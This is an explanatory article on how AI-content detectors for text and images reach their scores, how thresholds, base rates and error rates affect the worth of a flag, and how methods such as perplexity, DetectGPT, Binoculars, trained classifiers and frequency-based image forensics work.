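# AI-content detectors for text and images: how they decide, how often they err, and whether bias can be ruled out

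## What a detector decides and what its score means

AI-content detectors are programs that estimate, from a text or an image alone, whether a machine made it. They spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and teachers, publishers and websites started receiving undeclared machine-written work. A user pastes in an essay or uploads a picture, and the detector returns a number, a label such as "AI-generated", or both, but rarely a reason. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) described editors who screen submissions with imperfect detectors, and writers who deny using AI and cannot tell what triggered the result. Much of the argument about detectors, including the suspicion that some makers slant them on purpose, stems from this lack of explanation.

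Detectors' scores measure different things depending on the product. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities use, cuts a paper into overlapping segments of about five to ten sentences and gives each sentence a value from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). The Hawk, the student newspaper of Saint Joseph's University, reported this from the company's FAQ. Turnitin also computes a figure for the whole document, and according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023), educators had trouble interpreting the results. Pangram, a detector popular with journalists, reports the share of a text that it attributes to AI and shows its confidence separately. The essayist deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, complains that many readers take "100% AI" to mean "100% confidence", but a detector may attribute every sentence of a short note to AI on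 little evidence.

In a 2025 national survey of US public school teachers in grades 6 to 12, 43% used a detector regularly and another 27% had tried one, according to DeJager (2026), in *84% of students use AI for homework*. In an earlier survey reported by Education Week (2024), 68% of teachers had already used one, so detectors seem to have spread mostly before then. Fact-checkers also try to tell whether photographs are AI-generated. Pangram's partners include NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, as well as a manuscript-screening service and a content-moderation company, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). In July 2026 the newsletter platform Substack built Pangram into its site so that any user can scan a post. 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’* quotes writers who fear for their reputations, and one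 who uses AI in his work and sees no reason to apologise for it.

### Inferring origin and reading a watermark

A detector infers origin from the content, while a watermark reader looks for a hidden mark that the AI generator placed there. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains the difference. Anthropic uses a secret key to choose between equally suitable words, and anyone who holds the key can check whether a passage fits it. Detection companies don't have the key and look instead for habits of phrasing, such as frequent use of the word "quietly".

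Anthropic's reader can therefore show that Claude probably contributed to a passage, but not that a person wrote an unmarked one, since text from another company's model would carry a different mark or none. Claude's own text may also lack a detectable mark if it is very short or heavily paraphrased, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Coverage also varies between companies. When Anthropic announced its text marks in August 2026, OpenAI was concentrating on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

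Inference covers more cases, because a detector can score any text or image, even one from a generator that leaves no mark. But there is no answer key to check the result against, so the only way to learn how often a detector errs is to run it on items of known origin and count the mistakes.

### What counts as AI-generated

Counting errors presupposes that each item has a correct label. Once people and machines edit each other's work, many items have no obvious one.

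Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MixDetect*, treat AI editing of text as a matter of degree. They separate scope, the proportion of words that the AI affected (Q), from intensity, the average size of the change to those words (M), and multiply the two to get an overall magnitude:

S = Q × M

An assistant that lightly adjusts 60% of the words (intensity 0.2) and one that almost completely rewrites 15% of them (intensity 0.8) both give S = 0.12. A teacher might forgive the first and punish the second. When Bao and colleagues ran their detector on texts that language models had been asked to polish more and more heavily, scope (the share of words changed) rose steadily while intensity stayed fairly stable. Proofreading gradually became rewriting as the AI changed more words, and it is hard to see where a label should switch from "human" to "AI".

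Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ask how much AI involvement a detector should flag. A model might write the whole text, rephrase a non-native speaker's draft, or correct the grammar. They leave the choice to the institution. They expect that a school with a strict limit on false positives would let grammar-corrected essays through but miss more machine-written ones. This is workable, but the threshold then determines what counts as AI-written.

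In 2024 Instagram began labeling real photographs "Made with AI" after routine retouching. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled 'Made With AI' When They're Not* (2024) showed an Istanbul street scene that got the label after an editor removed one speck of dust with Photoshop's Generative Fill tool. Instagram's owner, Meta, based the label on signals that editing software leaves in the file, not on how the picture looked. The signal was accurate, since the editor had used an AI tool. Meta acknowledged that minor retouching had triggered the label and changed the wording to "AI info", according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*. Meta tells users that an AI tool that only changes an image's size or colour may also leave such a signal.

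Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required AI providers to mark AI-generated or manipulated content, except for "standard editing". The European Commission's guidelines on the Act (2026) exempt grammar correction, noise reduction, and the removal of red-eye and dust spots. Paraphrase that changes style, structure and meaning needs a mark, as does adding or removing a person when that changes what the picture conveys. Work that mixes human and machine contributions counts as synthetic if the machine's part goes beyond standard editing. Under these guidelines, the Istanbul photo needed no mark.

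The European Commission lists AI translation among the exempt edits, while Anthropic watermarks translations because Claude chooses every word of them. A novelist who has Claude translate her chapter may therefore end up with text that the law treats as lightly edited but a watermark reader flags. The experts who drafted the EU's accompanying code of practice tried to separate "AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content for labelling, but deleted that taxonomy from their second draft, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026).

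Researchers often avoid the question of how to classify mixed text by testing detectors only on passages written entirely by a person or entirely by a language model. Jabarian and Imas, for example, used human passages from before 2020 and passages that a model had written in full. Error rates from such a test apply only to those two kinds of text. When a person and a model have both contributed to a text, "false positive" may have no agreed meaning.

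### Score, threshold and the two kinds of error

Most detectors give each item a score, usually from 0 to 1, with higher scores for items that look more machine-made. To get a yes or no, the detector's maker or user picks a threshold, and the detector flags every item that scores at or above it. Each item then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it was flagged and whether it was actually machine-made.

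| | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-generated** | Right flag (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| **Human-made** | Wrong flag (false positive) | Right pass (true negative) |

The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that the detector flags. The false negative rate is the share of AI-generated items that it fails to flag. With s for the score, t for the threshold and a vertical bar for "given that":

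false positive rate = P(s ≥ t | human-made)

false negative rate = P(s < t | AI-generated)

Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither depends on how many items of the other kind are checked. The base rate is the share of all checked items that are actually AI-generated, and it doesn't depend on the detector.

Raising the threshold makes a detector flag fewer human and AI items, so false positives fall and false negatives rise, or at best stay the same. Jabarian and Imas tested this on OriginalityAI, a commercial detector, using text from the model Claude Opus 4. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the human passages it flagged from nearly 3 to about 1 in 1,000, but increased the AI passages it missed from 299 to 424 in 1,000. The same change barely affected GPTZero, a rival product, because almost none of its scores lay between 0.1 and 0.9.

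The right threshold depends on which mistake does more harm. A university that opens a misconduct case because of a flag needs a high threshold, while a moderator who only wants a shortlist for human review can use a low one. Jabarian and Imas recommend starting from a "policy cap", for example a false positive rate of at most 0.5%. The institution adjusts each detector's threshold to meet the cap and then compares how much AI text each detector misses.

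The cap avoids the problem that raw scores are not comparable across products. In the same study, the threshold that best separated AI restaurant reviews from human ones was 0.95 for GPTZero, 0.33 for OriginalityAI and 0.002 for Pangram. Pangram's best threshold for novel excerpts was 1.0. The exact figures matter little, because when a detector separates two groups cleanly, any threshold in the gap between them works equally well. But they are enough to show that a score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance that a machine wrote the text.

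AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is a summary that avoids thresholds. It is the chance that a detector scores a random AI item above a random human one:

AUROC = P(score of AI item > score of human item)

AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It is useful for comparing detectors, but it can badly mislead anyone who wants to know how a detector performs at the threshold in use. OriginalityAI's AUROC on Claude Opus 4 text was above 0.98 in every genre that Jabarian and Imas tested, but with the threshold at 0.5, the detector still missed 37% of that model's passages. Many AI passages had low scores that were still higher than nearly all the human ones.

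### What a flag is worth

A student or photographer whose work is flagged wants to know how likely it is that a flagged item is AI-generated. Neither error rate gives this probability by itself. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, calculates it from the base rate b, the false positive rate f, and the share of AI items the detector catches, c, which is 1 minus the false negative rate.

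P(AI-generated | flagged) = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

The numerator is the share of all items that are both AI-generated and flagged. The denominator is the share of all items that are flagged, whether or not they are AI-generated.

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 10% of them written by AI, with a detector that catches 90% of AI essays and has a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the 100 AI essays and 9 of the 900 human essays. A flagged essay therefore has a 91% chance of being AI-written and a 9% chance of being the student's own work.

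Suppose a picture desk checks 1,000 news photos, 2% of them fake, with a detector that catches 90% of fakes and has a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 18 of the 20 fakes and 98 of the 980 real photos, so only 18 of the 116 flags, about 16%, are correct.

Two things changed between the examples, and each does damage by itself. Had the picture desk's detector kept the false positive rate at 1%, about 10 real photos would have drawn flags and a flag would have been right 65% of the time. Had the school's detector wrongly flagged 10% of human essays, 90 wrong flags would have sat beside the 90 right ones. An equivalent form of Bayes' rule, in odds, keeps the two influences apart:

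odds after a flag = odds before × c / f

The detector contributes the ratio c/f, which is 90 for the school and 9 for the picture desk. The starting odds depend on where the detector is used, and are 1 to 9 for the essays and 1 to 49 for the photos.

The picture desk's detector also passes 884 photos, of which 2 are fake, so a pass lowers the chance that a photo is fake from 2% to about 0.2%. Such a detector is a poor basis for accusing a photographer, but it is a reasonable way to decide which pictures to examine first.

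The base rate is the input that users are least likely to have. Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023) reports an earlyHowever figure for student work, in which Turnitin's detector scored 3.5% of 38 million submissions as at least 80% AI-written. If the base rate were 3.5% instead of 10%, and the error rates stayed the same, about 77% of the school's flags would be right. For journalism, Columbia Journalism Review cites University of Maryland researchers who used Pangram and found AI text in more than 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. But both figures count flags, which include mistakes. The picture desk, for example, flagged 11.6% of its photos when 2% were fake. Surveys of users have a different fault. DeJager reports that 84% of high school students told the College Board they had used generative AI for schoolwork, but that figure includes anyone who used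 it once to brainstorm.

### Small error rates over many submissions

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023. The university's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023) applies Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of 1% to the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022, and estimates that around 750 could have been wrongly flagged. This assumes that Turnitin's rate was accurate and that humans wrote all 75,000 papers, which is a fair approximation because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year. THE Journal reported that Turnitin's claim of less than 1% covered documents in which the detector found more than 20% AI writing, so the number of papers with some wrongly flagged passage could have been higher.

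The same sum can be done for one person who submits often. If each human-written piece has a probability p of drawing a false flag, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one false flag in n pieces is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n pieces get through. At p = 1%, a student who hands in 10 essays has a 9.6% chance of a false flag, one who hands in 40 has a 33% chance, and the odds pass even at the 69th. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the company estimates its rate at roughly 1 in 10,000. If that is right, a Substack writer with 500 posts faces a chance of about 5%.

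The assumption that false flags are independent is doubtful, because one student's essays share vocabulary, sentence habits and often a subject, so whatever caused one false flag may well cause another. Vanderbilt University also cited evidence that detectors flag non-native English writers more often than others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a detector wrongly flags one in five essays by 5% of students and never wrongly flags the other 95%, for an average error rate of 1%. Over 40 essays, the formula with p = 1% predicts that a third of students will get a false flag, but only about 5% will, and each of them will get around eight. Applying the formula to each group with its own p would give the right answer, but a school that knows only the average cannot do that. Clustering does not change Vanderbilt's figure of 750, because the expected total does not depend on how the errors are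 distributed among students.

Clustering also makes a second flag weaker evidence. Suppose a student used AI either for two essays or for neither, with starting odds of 1 to 9 that they used it, as in the school example. If each honest essay had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, the first flag would raise the odds to 10 to 1 and the second to 900 to 1. For a student in the unlucky group, whose honest essays are flagged one time in five, the same two flags raise the odds to only a little over 2 to 1.

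## How text detectors reach a score

If a detector keeps flagging essays a student wrote without AI, it presumably classifies some feature of the student's writing as a sign of AI. Which feature depends on how the detector reaches its score. Some detectors run the text through a language model and measure how predictable the words are. Others are neural networks trained to classify text using labelled human and AI examples. The predictability methods came first and are easier to understand, but the best-known commercial detectors now rely on trained classifiers.

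### Measuring predictability

A language model goes through a text from left to right and gives every possible next word a probability. (Models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on using closed commercial models for detection, the word after "President" is "Joe" with probability 0.37, "Biden" with 0.24 and "Donald" with 0.11. When a model writes, it picks each word from such a list, usually from near the top. People don't choose words from such a list, so they more often use words to which the model gives a lower probability.

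Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number for the whole text:

PPL = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first word, p₂ the probability of the second given the first, and so on for n words. Take two strings of four words each:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable string | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 2.2 |
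| Surprising string | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.00004 | 12.6 |

A perplexity of 2.2 means that the model was on average about as uncertain as if it had to choose between 2.2 equally likely words. Researchers often work with the logarithm, which turns the product into an average:

log PPL = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

With natural logarithms, the two strings come to 0.80 and 2.53. The simplest detector flags every text whose perplexity falls below a threshold. But perplexity depends on the subject and genre as well as the author, so a person's thank-you note may be more predictable than a chatbot's surrealist poem. The better predictability methods are mostly attempts to remove the influence of subject and genre.

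### GLTR, DetectGPT and Binoculars

GLTR, a tool presented by Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush in 2019, uses each word's rank as well as its probability. A word with a probability of 0.1 may be the model's first choice where many words would fit, or a distant second where another word has 0.9. GLTR shows both figures and the entropy, which measures how widely the model's predictions are spread at that point. It colours the text accordingly and leaves a human reader to judge. A passage in which nearly every word comes from the top of the list looks suspicious, because the tool is based on the assumption that generators favour top-ranked words. *DeepTrust* (2022), which considered GLTR for checking financial news, reports an 18% improvement in readers' detection rate, but notes that GLTR was built around certain models, such as GPT-2, and did worse on text from others.

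DetectGPT compares a text with slightly altered copies of itself. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, started from a guess about how models write. Since a model picks words that it rates as likely, almost any change to its text should make the text less likely. A person's sentence has no such privileged position, and a small change may move its probability either way. To make the copies, Mitchell and colleagues blanked out two-word stretches until 15% of the words were gone, and had a second model, T5, fill the gaps. They then calculated

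d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

where x is the original text, x̃ stands for the altered copies, and p is the probability under the model suspected of writing it. Suppose a passage has a log-probability of −200 and its copies average −215. Then d is 15, which points to a machine. If another passage starts at −260 and its copies average −259, d is −1, which points to a person. Because each text serves as its own yardstick, a dull subject no longer counts against the writer so heavily. In practice Mitchell and colleagues also divided d by the spread of the copies' scores, which improved AUROC by about 0.02.

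They tested this on 500 news articles and on machine-written continuations of each article's first 30 tokens. Averaged over five generators, AUROC was 0.97, compared with 0.87 for the best earlier measure (a version of GLTR's ranks) and 0.83 for plain probability. The weakest result was 0.79, for the largest generator on passages from a question-answering dataset. But the main experiments scored each text with the same model that had produced the machine examples. A teacher rarely knows which model a student might have used, and outsiders could not look up such probabilities for ChatGPT, the most likely choice in 2023.

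DetectGPT was also slow because it had to score around a hundred copies of every text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) avoids the copies by comparing each word with the model's alternatives at that position, which takes a single pass. Closed models provide the probabilities of only some candidate words, so Glimpse, a later method, estimates the rest.

Binoculars uses two models and divides one kind of surprise by another. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, who described it in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), wanted to fix what *DACTYL* (2025) calls the "capybara" problem. Someone who asks a chatbot for a paragraph about a capybara doing astrophysics will get words that rarely occur together, and therefore a high perplexity, although a machine wrote them. The remedy is a quantity named cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other at each point in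 the text. It estimates how much surprise the context would produce even if a machine were writing. The score is

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

where X-PPL is the cross-perplexity, and a low score indicates AI. The surprising string above had a log-perplexity of 2.53. If it came from the capybara paragraph, log X-PPL might be 3.2 and B would be 0.79. In a routine email, log X-PPL might be only 2.3, which gives 1.10. With a threshold of 0.9, Binoculars would flag the string in the first setting and pass it in the second.

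### What replaced them

All of these methods need a model whose predictions resemble those of the generator. That was easy when the generators were open models such as GPT-2, but the most popular ones are now closed, and they write differently from the small open models that detectors use as stand-ins. *GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested Binoculars on text from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars caught 42% of the AI-written essays and none of the AI-written scientific abstracts. Its AUROC on abstracts was 0.40, which means that when it compared a human abstract with an AI one, it rated the human abstract as more machine-like about 60% of the time.

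The team behind this test sells a competing detector. The team ran Binoculars with a pair of Llama 2 models from 2023, and newer pairs might do better. But Binoculars also did poorly in *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detectors for mathematical writing. It caught 1.5% of the AI-polished texts in a benchmark called MIRAGE, and Fast-DetectGPT caught 0.2%, while a trained classifier, EditLens, caught 71%. Polished text is hard for predictability methods to detect because many of the words are still the human writer's.

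Researchers continue to develop this approach. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT remain standard baselines, and *SPADE* (2026) runs both with newer model pairs. It also includes NTS, a 2026 method that scores a text at two "temperatures" (settings that flatten or sharpen a model's predictions) and uses the difference as its signal. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) derives a score from related models in one family. It reports an average of about 92% on a benchmark where it beats Binoculars, but its experiments used only small models.

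Another method, which commercial detectors don't use, is to ask a chatbot. In 2023 this was bad advice, as the business professor Ethan Mollick told teachers. But *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that leading models, when prompted to estimate how much of a document is AI-written, rarely mistake a fully human one for AI.

### How a trained classifier learns

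To build a trained classifier, developers collect texts of known origin and label each one "human" or "AI". They usually start from a network that already represents ordinary language well. For example, *Vanguard*, an open detector, starts from ModernBERT-large. The network converts a text into a long list of numbers, and a final layer converts that list into a raw score for each label. During training, an algorithm compares the output with the correct label for many thousands of examples, adjusting the network's internal weights slightly each time to reduce the error. Developers don't specify which features of the text the network should use, such as predictability or sentence length.

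A standard formula, the softmax, turns the raw scores into numbers that add up to 1. With z for a raw score and e for the base of natural logarithms:

AI score = e^(z for AI) / (e^(z for AI) + e^(z for human))

Raw scores of 2 for AI and −1 for human give 0.95. This figure depends partly on the mix of training examples. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants, trained such a classifier on about 50,000 human abstracts and 99,000 AI ones. A network trained on two AI texts for every human one in effect learns a base rate of two thirds, which may be far from the rate among the texts it later checks.

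The KAKENHI study also shows how easily a classifier can score well for the wrong reason. Two language models had each written a version of nearly every human abstract. If the researchers had split the texts at random, an abstract might have landed in the training set and its AI version in the test set, and the network could have used their shared subject matter. The researchers therefore kept all versions of a project in the same set, so every test text described a project that was new to the network.

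### Matched pairs and hard-negative mining

In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe in unusual detail how they built a commercial detector. They began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before undeclared AI text was common. More than half were reviews, a quarter were books, and only 23,000 were pieces of student writing. Prompting a language model for an equal number of arbitrary texts would have produced a poor training set, because those texts would have skewed towards certain subjects and lengths, and the classifier could have learned those instead of the style.

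Emi and Spero paired each human text in the training set with a machine-written one, called a "synthetic mirror". For a restaurant review, they asked a model to review the same business with the same star rating and roughly the same length. For an essay, they first asked for a suitable title, then for an essay with that title. Sometimes they also gave the model the original's opening sentences, which pushes it towards the author's style and makes the two texts harder to tell apart. They removed giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay", because a classifier that relied on them would fail once a student deleted them.

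More data of this kind stopped helping at around 40,000 examples per type of text. Even with 100,000 per type, accuracy did not get above 98%. Most examples were so easy that the network already classified them almost perfectly and learned nothing more from them. Emi and Spero therefore went looking for human texts that the classifier got wrong. This is hard-negative mining: "negative" means that the right answer is "not AI", and "hard" that the classifier missed it. The procedure goes as follows:

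1. Train a classifier on an initial set of human texts and their mirrors.
2. Run it on the whole pool of human texts and collect the ones it flags, all of which are false positives.
3. Have a language model write a mirror for each.
4. Add the flagged texts and their mirrors to the training set, retrain, and repeat until the classifier stops improving.

The mirrors also matter in the later rounds. If the classifier wrongly flags an encyclopedia article about a river and the developers add only that article to the training data, labelled "human", the network might learn that articles about rivers are always human-written. When they also add a machine-written article about the same river, the network has to rely on some other difference to tell the two apart.

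On human texts held out from training, the average false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. For Wikipedia articles it fell from 5.34% to 0.05%. These are the company's own figures, and some are inconsistent. The results table shows false positives on email falling from 6.6% to zero, but another passage gives 0.8% for a version that had trained on no email. According to the text, performance on student writing did not change, but the table shows a drop from 0.75% to 0.04%. The overall improvement is large enough that these discrepancies don't cast doubt on it, but it applies to the kinds of text in the pool, because mining cannot find errors on a kind of writing that the developers never collected.

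Later versions of Pangram changed what the network predicts. For Pangram 3, Pangram Labs had three commercial models edit human texts according to 303 instructions, such as "Make this more descriptive". Because the developers had the originals, they could label each result with the amount of editing. The network, EditLens, learned to predict that amount on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI). *Pangram 3.3*, the model card by Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), divides the scale into four equal bands: human, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and AI. *Pangram 4 Technical Report*, by Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026), again describes a trained classifier, with more attention to documents in which human and AI passages alternate.

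### What is public about GPTZero and OriginalityAI

According to Emi and Spero, GPTZero originally judged text by its predictability, using perplexity and "burstiness", the variation of perplexity over the course of a text. The theory was that people mix plain and surprising passages more than machines do. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors in June 2026, still described GPTZero this way. But Adam and colleagues, who build GPTZero, describe a neural network trained on labelled examples, and say they chose this design because it performed better than predictability methods on familiar kinds of text. Their account is probably more reliable because it is first-hand.

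The network sorts documents into human, AI and mixed, and divides the AI class into pure AI text, human text that AI has polished, and AI text that AI has paraphrased. It also scores each sentence. The mixed class lets GPTZero report that a document is partly AI-written without suggesting that it is unsure. Before showing users a result, GPTZero changes low-confidence AI and mixed verdicts to human. The company does this to protect writers, since few users set their own thresholds, so the displayed score partly reflects a policy decision.

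Adam and colleagues list the contents of GPTZero's training database, which includes 16 million news documents, 8 million web articles and 234,000 essays. They group documents whose verdicts users have disputed to find weak spots, then collect more data of that kind. Pangram's mining serves a similar purpose, but Pangram knows its flagged texts are human, whereas a user who disputes a GPTZero verdict may be lying. GPTZero keeps its architecture, its settings, the prompts behind its AI examples and the share of paraphrased texts secret, so an outsider could not rebuild the detector from the paper. Pangram Labs has released the EditLens dataset and code, which let anyone train a similar model.

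Epoch AI describes OriginalityAI only in general terms, as a supervised classifier trained on a large body of labelled human and AI writing. Pangram and the current GPTZero are the same kind of detector. The description does not cover whether the human and AI examples match in subject, or how the developers deal with human texts that the classifier gets wrong. Pangram's experience suggests that these choices matter a great deal.

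### Short texts, formulaic prose and famous documents

Short texts are difficult for any detector because they contain little evidence. If the last word of the predictable string had a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.4, the string's perplexity would rise from 2.2 to 4.0, while the same change in a 400-word text would raise its perplexity by 0.6%. Trained classifiers also lose accuracy on short texts, though by differing amounts. SnapJudge found that Pangram 4's detection rate on scientific writing depends strongly on length, while its own detectors, built for that kind of text, still caught over 80% of AI-written proofs and 88% of AI-written prose below 100 words.

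Methods that measure predictability have trouble with formulaic prose. A contract or a lab report follows conventions that a language model has seen many times, so its words are easy to predict whoever wrote them. Plain vocabulary has a similar effect, which may partly explain the false flags on non-native writers. A trained classifier need not treat predictable text as suspicious, because it can learn that people also write contracts in formulaic language. It still has trouble with text that shows little individual style. Masrour and colleagues warn that Pangram 3.3 is more prone to false positives on bullet points, technical manuals, reference lists, templated writing and dense equations, and recommend it for long passages in complete sentences. In their own tests, the detector flagged only 0.01% of a large set of Amazon's technical documentation, which suggests that the problem is limited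 to some texts of these kinds.

The best-known false positives involve famous documents. In April 2023 a screenshot circulated in which GPTZero labelled part of the US Constitution "likely to be written entirely by AI". Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023) reported that another detector, ZeroGPT, also classified the text as AI-written, that OpenAI's own classifier rated it "unclear", and that passages from the Bible were flagged as well. Edward Tian, who created GPTZero, explained that the Constitution appears repeatedly in language models' training data. A model that has nearly memorised a text can predict each next word with near certainty. If it gave every word a probability of 0.95, the perplexity would be about 1.05, lower than that of almost any new text a chatbot would write.

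DetectGPT's altered copies should not help here. Changing a memorised sentence replaces near-certain words with very unlikely ones, so d would be large and the Constitution would look even more like machine text. Emi and Spero give the same failure as a reason for avoiding perplexity, using the Declaration of Independence as an example.

Trained classifiers seem to do better, but there is little evidence on this case. The OpenAI tool that gave the noncommittal answer in 2023 was a trained classifier, and OpenAI withdrew it that year because it was too inaccurate. In 2026 johnfn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, reported that Pangram rated the Constitution 100% human. That is only one user's check, and such a widely copied document may well have been among the human texts Pangram was trained on. Showing that the problem is gone would require a test on obscure human texts that language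 models have memorised but that are not in the classifier's training data.

Trained classifiers are weak on text unlike their training data. Mitchell and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer DetectGPT, arguing that a classifier tends to fit the topics it has seen and needs retraining for each new generator. This objection is weaker now that Emi and Spero have tested Pangram on seven open models it had not trained on and found that it caught over 99.6% of the output of each. But Adam and colleagues acknowledge that good results on familiar data are "overly optimistic", and that a detector built for current models may do badly on text from old, weak ones such as GPT-2.

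### Which scores come with a reason

Log-perplexity is an average with one term per word, so each word's contribution can be calculated exactly. In the surprising string, the second word, with a probability of 0.02, accounts for 39% of the total. If a perplexity detector flags an essay, a teacher can list the phrases that made the score low, and anyone with the same language model can check the list. DetectGPT compares whole passages and Binoculars divides one average by another, so both are less transparent, but their formulas still define what they measure.

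This explains why the score was low, but not why a low score should mean that a machine wrote the text. The Constitution scored low because the model could predict nearly every word, and the verdict was still wrong. With this explanation, a student in the same position could at least argue that lab reports are supposed to be predictable, or run the detector on her classmates' reports from before ChatGPT.

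A trained classifier has no comparable list of terms. Its score comes from a long chain of calculations in which every word affects how the network represents the others, so a word's contribution depends on its surroundings. Researchers can find features that a classifier might be using. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that "notably" is 27 times as frequent in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times. EditLens takes the raw words as input, so it could use this pattern, but the frequencies don't show whether "notably" affected a particular essay's score. Developers can highlight influential sentences afterward, as GPTZero does, but the highlights are estimates from a further calculation and may be wrong.

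Hard-negative mining makes a detector's scores harder to explain, because each round changes the weights to correct thousands of mistakes at once without recording any rule that a person could read. The resulting detector makes fewer errors than a perplexity threshold but gives a wrongly accused writer less to dispute. In *Pangram Space* (Masrour, 2026), which lets visitors explore how Pangram separates human from AI text, a Pangram engineer describes such networks as often "highly accurate, but mysterious and hard to explain".

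## How image detectors reach a score

Perplexity works for text because a language model gives every possible next word a probability. The most popular image generators provide nothing comparable for pixels, so most image detectors look for traces that the generating process leaves in the picture. Some traces are visible, such as the asymmetric shadows, unconvincing reflections in eyes and mismatched eye colours mentioned in *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023). Newer generators make fewer of these mistakes, so most detectors rely on statistical patterns too faint to see.

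### Patterns from enlarging a small picture

Most generators start from something much smaller than the finished picture. One generator in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) turns 100 numbers into a 1024 × 1024 pixel image. It is a GAN (generative adversarial network), which is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its output from photographs. Diffusion models, a more recent type, start from random noise and remove it in steps. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion do this on a small internal grid, and a component called the decoder enlarges the result. If the decoder enlarges by a factor of 8, a picture 512 pixels wide comes from a grid 64 wide.

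Enlarging means making up the missing pixels. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, describe the usual procedure in GANs, which is to put a zero after every value and then run a small filter that fills the gaps from neighbouring values. For a row of plain grey it might go like this:

| Step | Pixel values |
|---|---|
| Small row | 6, 6, 6 |
| Zeros inserted | 6, 0, 6, 0, 6, 0 |
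| Filter with weights 1 and 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| Filter with weights 1 and 0.95 | 6, 5.7, 6, 5.7, 6, 5.7 |

Unequal weights produce faint stripes in what should be flat grey, and in two dimensions the stripes form a checkerboard. Many generators learn these weights in training, and nothing guarantees that they will be equal.

The stripes are easier to find in the image's frequency spectrum. A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves, and the spectrum shows how strong each wave is. Slow waves make up the broad areas of light and dark, and fast ones make up the fine detail. Zhang and colleagues prove that inserting zeros copies the small picture's spectrum into the range of the fast waves. If a row of N values has the spectrum X, the lengthened row of 2N values has the spectrum

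X′(k) = X(k) for k < N, and X′(k) = X(k − N) for k ≥ N

This happens because wave k and wave k + N have the same height at every second position, and the zeros in between add nothing to the sum. The filter should then remove the copy. Removing too little leaves a peak in the spectrum, while removing too much blurs the picture, and both are signs that the picture was generated.

The position of the peaks depends on the enlargement factor. Corvi and colleagues compared three similar latent diffusion models. Two enlarge by a factor of 4 and leave a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels, with peaks at multiples of 1/4 of a cycle per pixel. The third enlarges by a factor of 8 and has peaks at multiples of 1/8.

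### Sensor noise and generator fingerprints

To make such patterns visible, researchers borrowed a technique from camera forensics. The pixels of a camera sensor differ slightly in their sensitivity to light, so each camera leaves a faint fixed pattern in all its photographs, and investigators can use it to match a photo to a device. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, applied the same steps to generators. They ran a denoising filter f over each image X and subtracted the result, which removes most of the scene and leaves a noise residual R. They then averaged the residuals of 1,000 images from one generator:

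R = X − f(X)

fingerprint ≈ (R₁ + R₂ + … + R₁₀₀₀) / 1000

Averaging 1,000 images reduces random noise by a factor of about 32 (the square root of 1,000) but leaves a constant pattern at full strength. The clear patterns in the spectra that research papers show therefore describe a generator's average output. A detector has only one picture, in which the same pattern is mixed with much stronger noise.

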